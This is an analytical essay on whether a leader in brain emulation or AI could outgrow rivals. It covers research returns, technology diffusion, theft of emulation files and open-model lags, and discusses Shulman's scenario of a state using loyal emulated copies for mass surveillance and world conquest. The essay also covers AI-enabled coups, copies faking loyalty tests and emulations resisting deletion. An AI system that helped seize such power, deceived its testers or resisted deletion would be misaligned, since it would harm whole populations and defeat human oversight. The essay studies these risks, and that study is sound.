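The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader's discoveries, which is much easier than making them. It expects much of this copying to happen through ordinary business. American AI systems might teach German workers to use existing German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI firms competed to give the instructions, the German firms might keep most of the gains. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes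 that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is an alliance led by the United States that extends its controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Another problem is that if 51 equal partners can leave 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Forethought answers that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

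How much of this follows from the growth equation depends on whether an economy of emulations or AIs would keep accelerating. Hanson expected growth to jump suddenly to a new, steady rate, at which the ratio between two separate economies would stay the same. He pointed out that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous technical change. But no machines could replace most workers then, so that period is weak evidence about a time when machines can. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI of this kind to accelerate growth significantly.

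An appendix to the essay considers a single company, a case closer to the 2008 argument. The company has a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and needs to own more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it starts with $1 trillion and doubles that every month for nine months, it reaches $512 trillion. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work, in which case the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later came to find faster doubling more plausible, because AI would improve a great deal before the company began to build.

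The calculation also holds everyone else's capital at $400 trillion. If the rest of the world doubled its capital once during those nine months, the company would need a tenth month. The company would never overtake the rest of the world if others could copy its machines and also double their capital every month. A temporary monopoly on emulated workers would therefore let the company overtake everyone else only if it could use those workers to build factories before others learned to build the same ones.

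A lead that would otherwise fade might become permanent if the leader used it to take something scarce. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90% of world output could claim most of the remaining solar energy and keep it after other countries had caught up technologically. Forethought isn't sure whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of the new resources, since others would see what was happening. Even a billionfold increase in energy would allow only about thirty doublings of output at the same efficiency, which would take two and a half years at one doubling a month.

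### Measured returns to research

Nobody can measure the returns to research on emulations, because none exist. Economists have tried to measure the returns to AI research instead, and their estimates fall on both sides of the dividing line.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two ways better AI helps research. Efficiency is how much research work a given amount of hardware can do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. In the paper's model, research accelerates by itself only if the returns on both are above 1. The central estimates of these returns are 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that sample each input at random to reflect its uncertainty, progress explodes in 49% of cases.

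The efficiency estimate is more relevant here because a working emulation of an engineer could already do nearly everything the engineer did at a desk, so capability would probably be a smaller problem. Efficiency is close to Shulman's e, and its estimated return is almost exactly at the threshold between a narrowing and a widening gap. With returns of 1.07 in the two-project comparison, the leader's advantage grows from 2.8 times to about 5 times in five years, while the follower's research grows about 470-fold. At the bottom of the range, 0.45, the advantage shrinks from 2.2 times to 1.3 times over the same period. At the top of the range, the leader's research becomes infinite after eight months, before the follower has started.

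The estimate allows all three outcomes, so it is weak evidence about who would win. The range is wide mainly because published figures for the speed of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the hardware that developers need for training and experiments. Emulations would become more efficient in different ways from AI software, largely by losing unnecessary biological detail, and those savings could run out sooner.

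Cunningham and colleagues used a different calculation and found that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining. They multiplied three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the resources devoted to research had both been growing about threefold a year;
- the increase in AI capability from more efficient software, which they put at 6.5 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests;
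- the increase in research effort from more capable AI, for which they had almost no direct evidence.

The product has to exceed 1, so each additional point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. To test this, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic had reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point. To reach 15%, the engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

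The comparison may overstate AI's contribution, because the authors think the engineers overestimated their gains, and engineering is only part of research. But it may also understate that contribution, because it averages over the whole period and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. It depends on the threefold growth in software efficiency, which comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth for AI software as a whole. Using that figure and changing nothing else would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to just under 8%, so the reported 9% would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said that the share of its research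 computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Two of the researchers behind the calibration described it as "very loose" in a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might not last but found none of the evidence overwhelming, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid one.

Cunningham and colleagues also considered reinvestment in the ordinary sense, where better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. This can make growth accelerate even if software research alone would not. It has the same effect as adding the hardware exponent to the software exponent in the emulation model. They warned that if progress accelerated, firms with only slightly different technical skill could end up with very different capabilities.

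### Whether hardware holds everyone back

These estimates matter less if researchers can't make progress without more machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* examines how four AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. If a laboratory uses much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper, that suggests one can replace the other. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. The two replace each other easily if the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of either holds back progress if it is below 1.

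The first version of the calculation gave 2.58, which favors a leader with millions of emulated researchers and limited hardware. The second version assumed that laboratories need experiments nearly as large as their biggest models, so research takes more hardware as the models grow, and it gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model behind the calculation, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

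Both results rest on 27 yearly observations. The paper had no direct data on research computing for most of those years, so it assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. It warns that its second result could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The two sources divide the computing differently, and their figures show how much the ratio depends on what counts as research.

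If the second version is more accurate for emulations, a leader gains little from having more emulated researchers than its rivals. Its progress depends mainly on how much hardware it can spare for testing new emulations. A follower with equally good hardware could then stay close despite having fewer researchers.

Research can also slow down because the easy improvements run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. METR has since tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At that rate, the whole speedup took roughly 5,600 hours, or about three years of full-time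 work for one person, though METR considers the 16-hour figure very uncertain. Six AI models started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and made only small contributions.

Emulated engineers should do better than those agents, since they could achieve whatever the original engineers could. But a contestant who starts from record 78 has fewer easy improvements left than one who started from record 1. A leading emulation project would likewise have fewer left than its follower, even if all its engineers were excellent.

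Acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a program with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. As that part becomes more efficient, the other comes to account for nearly all the resources the program uses, and improving the first part further hardly matters. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

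Emulations can be made more efficient only until they use the minimum computation that a person's thinking requires. Suppose the leader reaches that minimum in a year, and the follower starts a year after the leader and takes the same path. The leader's advantage is greatest around the time the follower starts. A year after that, their emulations cost the same to run, and the leader is ahead only in whatever it bought, built or seized in the meantime.

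## How fast rivals copy or catch up

When growth is fast, a one-year lead gives a far larger advantage than a one-month lead, so the leader's advantage depends heavily on how long it can expect to stay ahead. Rivals can catch up by learning the leader's methods or by working out similar ones themselves.

### Secrets and loyal staff

Hanson expected any lead to be short because knowledge would leak to rivals, as he thought it had from the first farmers and industrialists. In *Emulations Go Foom* he argued that humans had pulled much further ahead of other animals mainly because those animals could learn almost nothing from humans.

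Shulman answered in the comments that people quite commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, as at Google and the hedge fund Renaissance. Armies have kept secrets for much longer when the people involved believed in the cause. He thought the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported communism, and that counterintelligence against the Nazis had worked better. Hanson replied that he had claimed only that human projects leak to each other far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that nobody keeps secrets.

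Hanson and Shulman could both be right. Hanson doesn't put a number on the lead, and one much shorter than humanity's lead over chimpanzees could still last a century. A lead of only a few months would be enough for Shulman's argument.

Hanson and Shulman disagreed about how loyal the emulated staff would be. Hanson thought a project that wanted profit would scan sane people with high earning power, who were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". Shulman imagined a government that scanned only people it trusted, tested some copies to destruction, and regularly restored the rest from old saved states. Restoring an engineer from last month's backup would undo any disillusionment since then, but it would also erase what she had learned, so the project would lose some training to keep her loyal.

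Rivals can catch up by making the same discovery themselves, even if the secret never leaks. Between 1970 and 1974, three mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. But American academics published the basic idea in 1976, and in 1977 others found the practical method that Clifford Cocks had found at GCHQ four years earlier.

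### Britain's head start

Britain tried to keep its industrial methods from spreading abroad. In 1719 Parliament made it illegal to recruit skilled craftsmen for work abroad, and in 1774 it began to ban exports of textile machinery. Richard Arkwright set up his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a mill owned by one of Arkwright's partners, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790, nineteen years after Arkwright set up the Cromford mill, Slater had similar machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island.

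American industry as a whole took far longer to catch up. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 4% in 1800 to 23% in 1880, then fell to 14% by 1913. The American share was 7% in 1860 and passed Britain's between 1880 and 1900, and Germany's passed it between 1900 and 1913.

A large country can outproduce a small one without using better methods, so output per person is a fairer test of whether a rival has caught up. On Bairoch's figures, Germany in 1860 manufactured about as much per person as Britain had in 1800, so it was about 60 years behind. In 1913 it was roughly where Britain had been in 1880, about 33 years behind. By then the United States was ahead of Britain.

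Hanson was right that Britain's methods leaked, and Britain never made even a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. But its lead over its richest neighbours lasted for generations afterwards. Followers also needed capital, coal, railways and workers who could keep the machines running. A firm that obtained a copy of an emulated engineer would not have to train its own workers, as Slater did.

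### The atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium design in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb largely copied it. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, so espionage probably saved about two years.

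Having a drawing of the bomb didn't save the Soviet Union more time because it still had to find uranium, build reactors and wait for them to produce plutonium. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, four years after the first American one. The first Soviet reactor large enough to produce plutonium for bombs also came nearly four years after its American counterpart.

Britain's experience supports this. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Fuchs moved to a British laboratory in 1946. Britain therefore had much of the same knowledge without stealing it, but it didn't test a bomb until October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union. It had decided to build one only in 1947 and had less money to spend.

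The United States also misjudged its lead. In July 1949 the CIA put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one eight weeks after that estimate. A leader that plans to act in the last year of its advantage may therefore not know when that year has started.

### Measured delays in adopting technology

Britain and the bomb are only two cases. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over two centuries. Countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, and newer technologies spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years.

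Countries rarely recorded when they first used a technology, so these economists inferred the date from how its use grew afterward. Use typically grows quickly just after adoption and then levels off, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably adopted the technology later than one where it has leveled off. The method often fails on noisy data, and Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of their estimates.

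| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Fastest tenth of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 years | within 35 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | within 17 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | within 19 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | within 12 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | within 11 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | within 1 year |

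The averages include many poor countries that weren't racing anyone, so the last column is a better guide to what a serious rival can do. It still measures the delay since invention rather than the delay behind the leader. It also counts a country as having adopted computers when its people buy them. By this measure, a firm that rents emulated engineers has adopted emulations even if it doesn't know how to make one, so a short adoption lag may just reflect the leader's success at selling them.

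A country can get a technology early and still use it less than others do. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling behind in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about half as intensively as advanced ones, though mobile networks are an exception. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) reports that differences between countries in the use of a given technology shrink by about 4% a year. At that rate a gap takes about 17 years to halve, although gaps have closed faster for technologies developed since 1925.

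Even a rival with the right machines usually starts with higher costs, because people get better at a job by doing it. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied makers of memory chips and reported in 1994 that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one. Followers could still learn a lot from others, because the rest of the industry made far more chips than any single firm.

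If firms learned only from their own output, a leader that had made 30% of all chips so far would have costs per chip about 30% lower than a rival that had made 10%. If each firm also learns a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of its own, the difference falls to about 9%. Irwin and Klenow also found that most of this experience didn't carry over to the next generation of chips.

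A chip maker's experience can reach its rivals through shared suppliers and staff who change jobs. An emulated engineer's experience is stored in her file, so nobody can take it to another employer without taking the file.

### Stealing a trained worker

The Soviet Union got an atomic bomb design from its spies but still had to produce the plutonium. Samuel Slater brought British textile machinery designs to America but had to train his workforce. A rival that copied an emulation project's files would get both the design and the trained staff, and could run a thousand experienced engineers as soon as it had the hardware.

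A shortage of hardware would limit a rival that stole the emulations, much as a shortage of uranium limited the Soviet atomic bomb project, unless many computers were idle. But idle computers would also let the leader suddenly add many emulated workers, so theft would do most to end a lead when that lead was most valuable.

Copying a stolen human emulation might take long enough for a careful project to notice. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so scaling up Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for a simplified mouse model gives a file of one or two thousand terabytes. Sending that over a ten-gigabit connection would take roughly nine to nineteen days. But engineers who make emulations cheaper by removing detail will probably make the files smaller too, so the most valuable versions may be the easiest to steal.

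A rival that steals the leader's project gets it as it was on the day of the theft. If the rival was a year behind and takes a month to get the stolen version running, its lag falls from twelve months to one. It will stay about a month behind if it has as much hardware as the leader and improves the emulations as quickly. If it has less hardware, it will fall further behind and may need to steal a newer version.

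The stolen engineers might also refuse to cooperate, especially if the leader had chosen them for loyalty. But the thief could run many copies, offer them different terms or threaten them, and start again with a fresh copy if one refused. It could also ignore the engineers and study the software that runs them, which would contain most of the improvements that made the leader's emulations cheap to run.

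A leader that sells only services keeps its files away from customers, but an emulated engineer it rents out still talks to those customers. If she has worked on emulations, she may reveal something useful by accident or on purpose. The leader could reduce this risk by renting out copies saved before she learned anything about the project's methods. Those copies would be just as good at most other jobs.

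Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, treat computer security as one of the main factors in how dangerous emulations would be. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal. Thieves could then run emulations without owning any computers, so a lack of hardware would no longer hold anyone back.

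Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude that publishing the technology would make it safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, and might make it more dangerous if they can't. This is plausible because publication gives everybody the method. If the computers are secure, each group can run only as many emulations as its own hardware allows, and no one gains much from being first, but if they are insecure, the best hackers could run emulations on everyone else's machines. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research because they see some reasons to think computers can be secured.

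Recent evidence about ordinary software is less encouraging. According to Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*, a freely available AI model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, and each attack cost about $1,000. An emulation project could isolate its servers much better than a browser user can, but would also attract much more determined attackers.

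### How far AI developers trail each other

The most recent evidence on how quickly rivals catch up in software comes from AI developers. Researchers usually compare closed models, which the developer runs on its own servers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Leading developers of closed models sell services without releasing the model files, and an emulation project might do the same with its emulations.

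Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It measured the lag on each day by finding the last date when the best model of any kind wasn't clearly better than that day's leading open-weight model, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than that of the model it was catching up with. The average difference in scores was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

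*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares the hacking skill of open-weight and closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

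CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a closed model from February on hacking and to one from December 2025 overall. By October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
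| AISI, long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap between open and closed models may be wider than measured. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best systems, so outsiders can compare open models only with the closed models that have been released.

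A steady average can also hide sudden jumps. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. It also reports that DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it didn't fully catch up. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the large gains in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, the new open-weight leader, was still far behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws. The article suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

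Distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, lets a rival learn from a service without seeing the file behind it. A rival could similarly train a model on an emulated engineer's work, but the result would be an imitation of her rather than an emulation, and it might fail on problems unlike those in its examples.

Developers of closed AI models usually trail the leader by much less than developers of open models do. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks of each other that differed by less than 1.5 points on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error. Meta reached almost the same score two months later. These companies buy similar chips, read much of the same research and hire each other's staff. A secret emulation project would probably leak less to rivals, but it would also learn less from them.

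### Copying at higher speed

These cases make it hard to believe that secrecy alone could keep rich and determined rivals years behind in software. They don't rule out a lead of several months. Shulman claimed no more than that, and Hanson allowed for about a year. A longer lead is more plausible if rivals lack something they can't copy, such as chip factories.

In all these cases, the leader and its followers worked at roughly the same speed, but with emulations they might not. If the leader's researchers think a thousand times faster than people, they can do 83 years of thinking in the month that human engineers at a rival firm need to understand a stolen file. But if the rival can start the stolen emulations immediately, those emulations can study the software as fast as the leader's staff can. Most of the remaining delay would come from finding hardware, testing the emulations and persuading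 the people in charge to trust them.

Copying should therefore get faster as growth does, but we have no evidence that it would speed up by as much. If efficiency triples every year, roughly the rate that Cunningham and colleagues used for AI software, a four-month lag means a 1.4-fold difference in efficiency. If efficiency doubles every month, the same lag means a 16-fold difference, and rivals would have to copy each improvement in about sixteen days to keep the difference at 1.4-fold.

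## Turning an economic lead into military control

A leader whose rivals will catch up within months can still stay ahead for good if it uses those months to disarm them. In the comments under *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman described how a state might do this. His scenario has five steps:

1. A state with a large share of the world's computers on its territory develops cheap emulations, or takes over a private firm that has them.
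2. It scans only a few people, whom it chooses for intelligence, expertise and loyalty, and tests their copies exhaustively.
3. Some copies operate its military robots and others watch its population, so the government no longer has to fear a rebellion.
4. Other copies, running thousands or millions of times faster than people, make emulations far more efficient and set up new infrastructure within days.
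5. The state extends its control to the rest of the planet.

A state that turned its economic lead into military control of the world would be a singleton, with no rival authority anywhere. A singleton needn't be a tyranny. In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky gave two examples: a federal world government with its own army, and a system that 80% of the public could control by vote. He also distinguished between having the option of becoming a singleton and taking it. He found a future without a singleton abhorrent, because groups able to attack each other would spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence.

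Yudkowsky warned that scenarios like one he wrote combine many details, any of which could go wrong. If each of Shulman's five steps had an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all five happening would be about 33%.

### Would a government take over the project?

Shulman strongly doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the issues would leave a private emulation firm alone. Cheap emulations would push wages below what humans need to live on and upset the military balance. A democracy would have to deny emulations the vote or hand them political power. He thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson answered that nuclear weapons are only good for war, whereas firms and nations would adopt emulations for profit, as they would any cheaper technology.

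The United States has kept some strategic technologies under state control and left others to private companies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on bomb material and made most information about it secret. Private companies developed computers and aircraft, and the government bought what its armed forces needed. Emulations would have obvious civilian uses, as computers do, but they might also threaten the state itself, as bombs do.

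AI developers provide a partial test of Shulman's prediction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way, funded by some of the world's most powerful corporations. By then, a commission that advises Congress on China had proposed a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. So some officials saw the stakes roughly as Shulman did, but the government had not seized any of the developers. It may be too early to count this against his prediction, because none of those companies had a product that could replace most workers.

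A government might also get what it wanted without owning the firm, by signing a defence contract that gave it first use of the emulations and a say in who was scanned.

Shulman also considered a firm that governments left alone. Its chief executive would have to consider whether releasing emulations would lead to his death or to the collapse of the economy in which he hoped to spend his profits. He would also earn more if the emulations acted as a cartel. Shulman thought the executive might therefore scan close friends and relatives, then test whether the emulations still shared his values. Millions of copies with the same aims could then lobby and make deals with governments around the world. In this scenario the firm gains control of the state, and the later steps are much the same.

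### Whether copies would stay loyal

Hanson objected to the second step because twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Adult twins are a weak comparison because they have led separate lives for decades, while two copies made this morning differ by only a few hours of memory. But people with identical characters can still want incompatible things. If a selfish man is copied and only one copy can keep running, each will want to be that one. Copies are reliable allies only if they care more about a common cause, or about each other, than about their own survival.

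In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. To build one, a project saves a file of a trusted person and puts copies of her through psychological tests and staged situations while monitoring the software. Because the copies might still change their minds as their experiences diverge, each agrees beforehand to work for a limited time and then accept deletion, after which a fresh copy from the same file takes over.

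Some people might agree to be copied even if many of their copies would die. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. He acknowledged that the survey asked about a copy that replaces the original, not about several copies of the same person. But he thought a soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her life. If only one adult in 100,000 were willing, a country with 200 million adults would still have 2,000 candidates.

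Even a project that wanted only profit would have reason to choose loyal people. It could save a worker's state when she was most alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also limit its copying to keep its own wages from collapsing, and could keep its monopoly profits without relying on patents. In a competitive market, self-sacrificing workers might therefore displace the others even if nobody was planning a war.

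Hanson later softened his view of copies in *The Age of Em*, where members of a clan trust each other more than they trust outsiders. But they could trust each other and still not obey a government. A clan might bargain with the government, as a union does, and would be in a strong position if the army consisted of its copies.

Testing has limits too. A candidate who knows that passing will get her copied billions of times has good reason to fake the right answers. The examiners could run the same test on a thousand copies, none of whom would remember the others' attempts, so she would have to fake consistently without practice. They would find it harder to stage a convincing order to disarm a foreign country, and the real order might provoke a reaction that no test had revealed. Nearly all the copies of one person may refuse an order together, whereas a general with an army of conscripts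 can carry on if 1% refuse. The state could spread this risk by copying ten different people, but it would then have to keep ten lineages loyal and stop them from plotting with each other.

Shulman's method suits guards better than researchers, because restoring a copy from an old file erases what that copy has learned. To keep a researcher's knowledge, Shulman would save new versions after training and have earlier versions check the newer ones. This slows research, but the fourth step relies on very fast research.

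The third step, control at home, depends on how cheap emulations have become. Shulman suggested that a country might have one copy for each of its other residents, and that these copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. If a copy costs $10 an hour to run, assigning one to watch each of 330 million people around the clock costs about $29 trillion a year, close to the annual output of the United States. At ten cents an hour, it costs $290 billion. A leader that has only just crossed the cost threshold couldn't afford one watcher per person, though a dictator might manage with far fewer.

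*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about AI. Anyone who seizes power needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. AI systems loyal to a single leader could do their jobs instead. Emulations would complicate this, because each would be a person with her own opinions about the leader.

### The eviction dilemma

Shulman argued in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" that Hanson's peaceful scenario also depends on obedient copies. If copies like the Alices, the redundant programmers in Hanson's scenario, resist deletion, the owners of capital will probably lose their property. But if owners can make them submit, somebody could use the same control for conquest. Shulman took the threat of revolt seriously because people's power to act politically or violently often depends more on numbers, skills and access to weapons than on legal ownership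 of capital. The Alices could also find allies among the many other emulations who expect to be deleted next.

Hanson thought such a revolt implausible. He asked whether his critics really couldn't imagine great inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich. Shulman replied that most genocides of the previous hundred years had been directed at unusually prosperous minorities. Even if that is true, we can't infer from it how often prosperous minorities become victims, and many have lived in unequal countries for generations without being massacred.

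An owner can have partial control over emulations that don't fully obey him. He can cut off the power to Alice's servers without her consent, and she can't stop him if people guard the building and she has no access to the outside world. This control is enough to evict her but useless for conquest, since nobody would give weapons to someone who obeys only because she is locked in. It would probably last only until emulations ran the power stations and the police, because the owner would then need some of them to help him evict the others.

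Owners could also make eviction less like death by letting evicted emulations run very slowly. Suppose Alice costs $10 an hour at full speed and the cost falls in proportion to her speed. At a thousandth of full speed, she costs about $7.30 a month. If capital doubles every month, as in Hanson's faster growth scenarios, $7.30 in savings would earn enough to run her indefinitely. Storing her file would add somewhat to the cost, however slowly she ran. She would experience only about 44 minutes of each month, but she might well prefer that to a revolt she could lose. Somebody would have to protect her savings once she was too slow to do it herself.

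Emulations might also obey some orders and refuse others. Human police officers evict tenants they feel sorry for, but many would refuse to fire on a crowd. A society could staff its courts and police with copies who would enforce the law but would refuse to invade another country. Shulman's own example of copies upholding a liberal constitution fits this pattern.

Peaceful property rights are therefore possible without an army of fanatics. But the middle cases do little to stop a government that wants such an army, because it can choose different people to scan. Shulman's dilemma is better evidence that conquest would be feasible than that anyone would attempt it.

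### Why factories are not yet weapons

Even a loyal workforce with a factory that can build anything would need a working design for weapons that could defeat an enemy. Yudkowsky acknowledged in "Total Nano Domination" that self-copying machines would not be enough. By one calculation he cited, some of these machines could spread across the Earth in two days, but he thought a group with a week's lead might still lack the time to design and debug its weapons.

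Emulated engineers would speed up weapons design more than field trials. A leader that skipped the trials would risk losing the war if its untested weapons failed.

The leader would also have to divert production from civilian uses. It wouldn't need the largest economy to outspend all other countries combined. For example, a state with 30% of world output that spent a fifth of it on arms would spend about 1.7 times as much as the rest of the world if every other country spent a twentieth. Hanson noted in "Total Tech Wars" that the best strategy in a war is sometimes to grow quietly and convert resources into military power only at the end. But other countries can also convert their production, as the United States did when it raised military spending from about 2% of output in 1940 to around 40% in 1944.

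Economic superiority has helped countries win wars, but it has not reliably decided them. Mark Harrison estimates in *The Economics of World War II* (1998) that the American, British and Soviet economies together produced a little over twice as much in 1942 as those of Germany, Italy and Japan. The Allies won three years later. The American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, but the war still lasted nearly four years. Germany lost on the eastern front despite having the larger economy. Soviet output in 1942 was about two-thirds of Germany's, but the Soviet Union built more than twice as many tanks and had help from its allies.

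Wealth has been a less reliable advantage in smaller wars. The United States failed to defeat North Vietnam, though its economy was more than a hundred times as large. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger, judging strength by population and armed forces. He reported that the stronger side won about 70% of them, but only about half of those since 1950.

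Better technology can overcome a large economic disadvantage. Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about 5%. Twenty years later, Britain used steamships and better guns to defeat China in the First Opium War. It gained Hong Kong and trading rights but didn't take over the government of China. The case supports Shulman's view by suggesting that a research lead could matter more than a large economy, but it also shows that a country can win a war without gaining control of its opponent.

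A technological lead over one country may mean little against another. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from the late 1990s, gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait, in which the American-led coalition beat an Iraqi army that was outnumbered, a generation behind in technology and without allies. That victory is weak evidence about how a war between equals would go. The paper predicts that once factories can copy themselves, a country's military potential will depend first on its position in the technology race and second on its natural resources. It adds that most countries have enough resources for an arsenal far larger than any in history. A rival that learned to build self-copying factories could then rearm very quickly.

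Recent writers expect automated industry to begin more gradually. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes an early stage in which AI directs human workers in physical jobs, and a later one in which robots build more robots. Hendrycks and colleagues think national power will come to depend on how capable a country's AI is and how many advanced chips the country has to run it, because chips turn capital into labour. In both accounts the leader needs a large stock of machines as well as capable software, and rivals can see some of those machines by satellite.

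### What a nuclear arsenal would still prevent

Shulman wrote that a foreign attack on his hypothetical emulation state would mean nuclear war, as it would today. An attack by that state on another nuclear power would also mean nuclear war. In his scenario, the state builds new infrastructure and then gains worldwide control, but he doesn't explain what happens to other countries' nuclear missiles.

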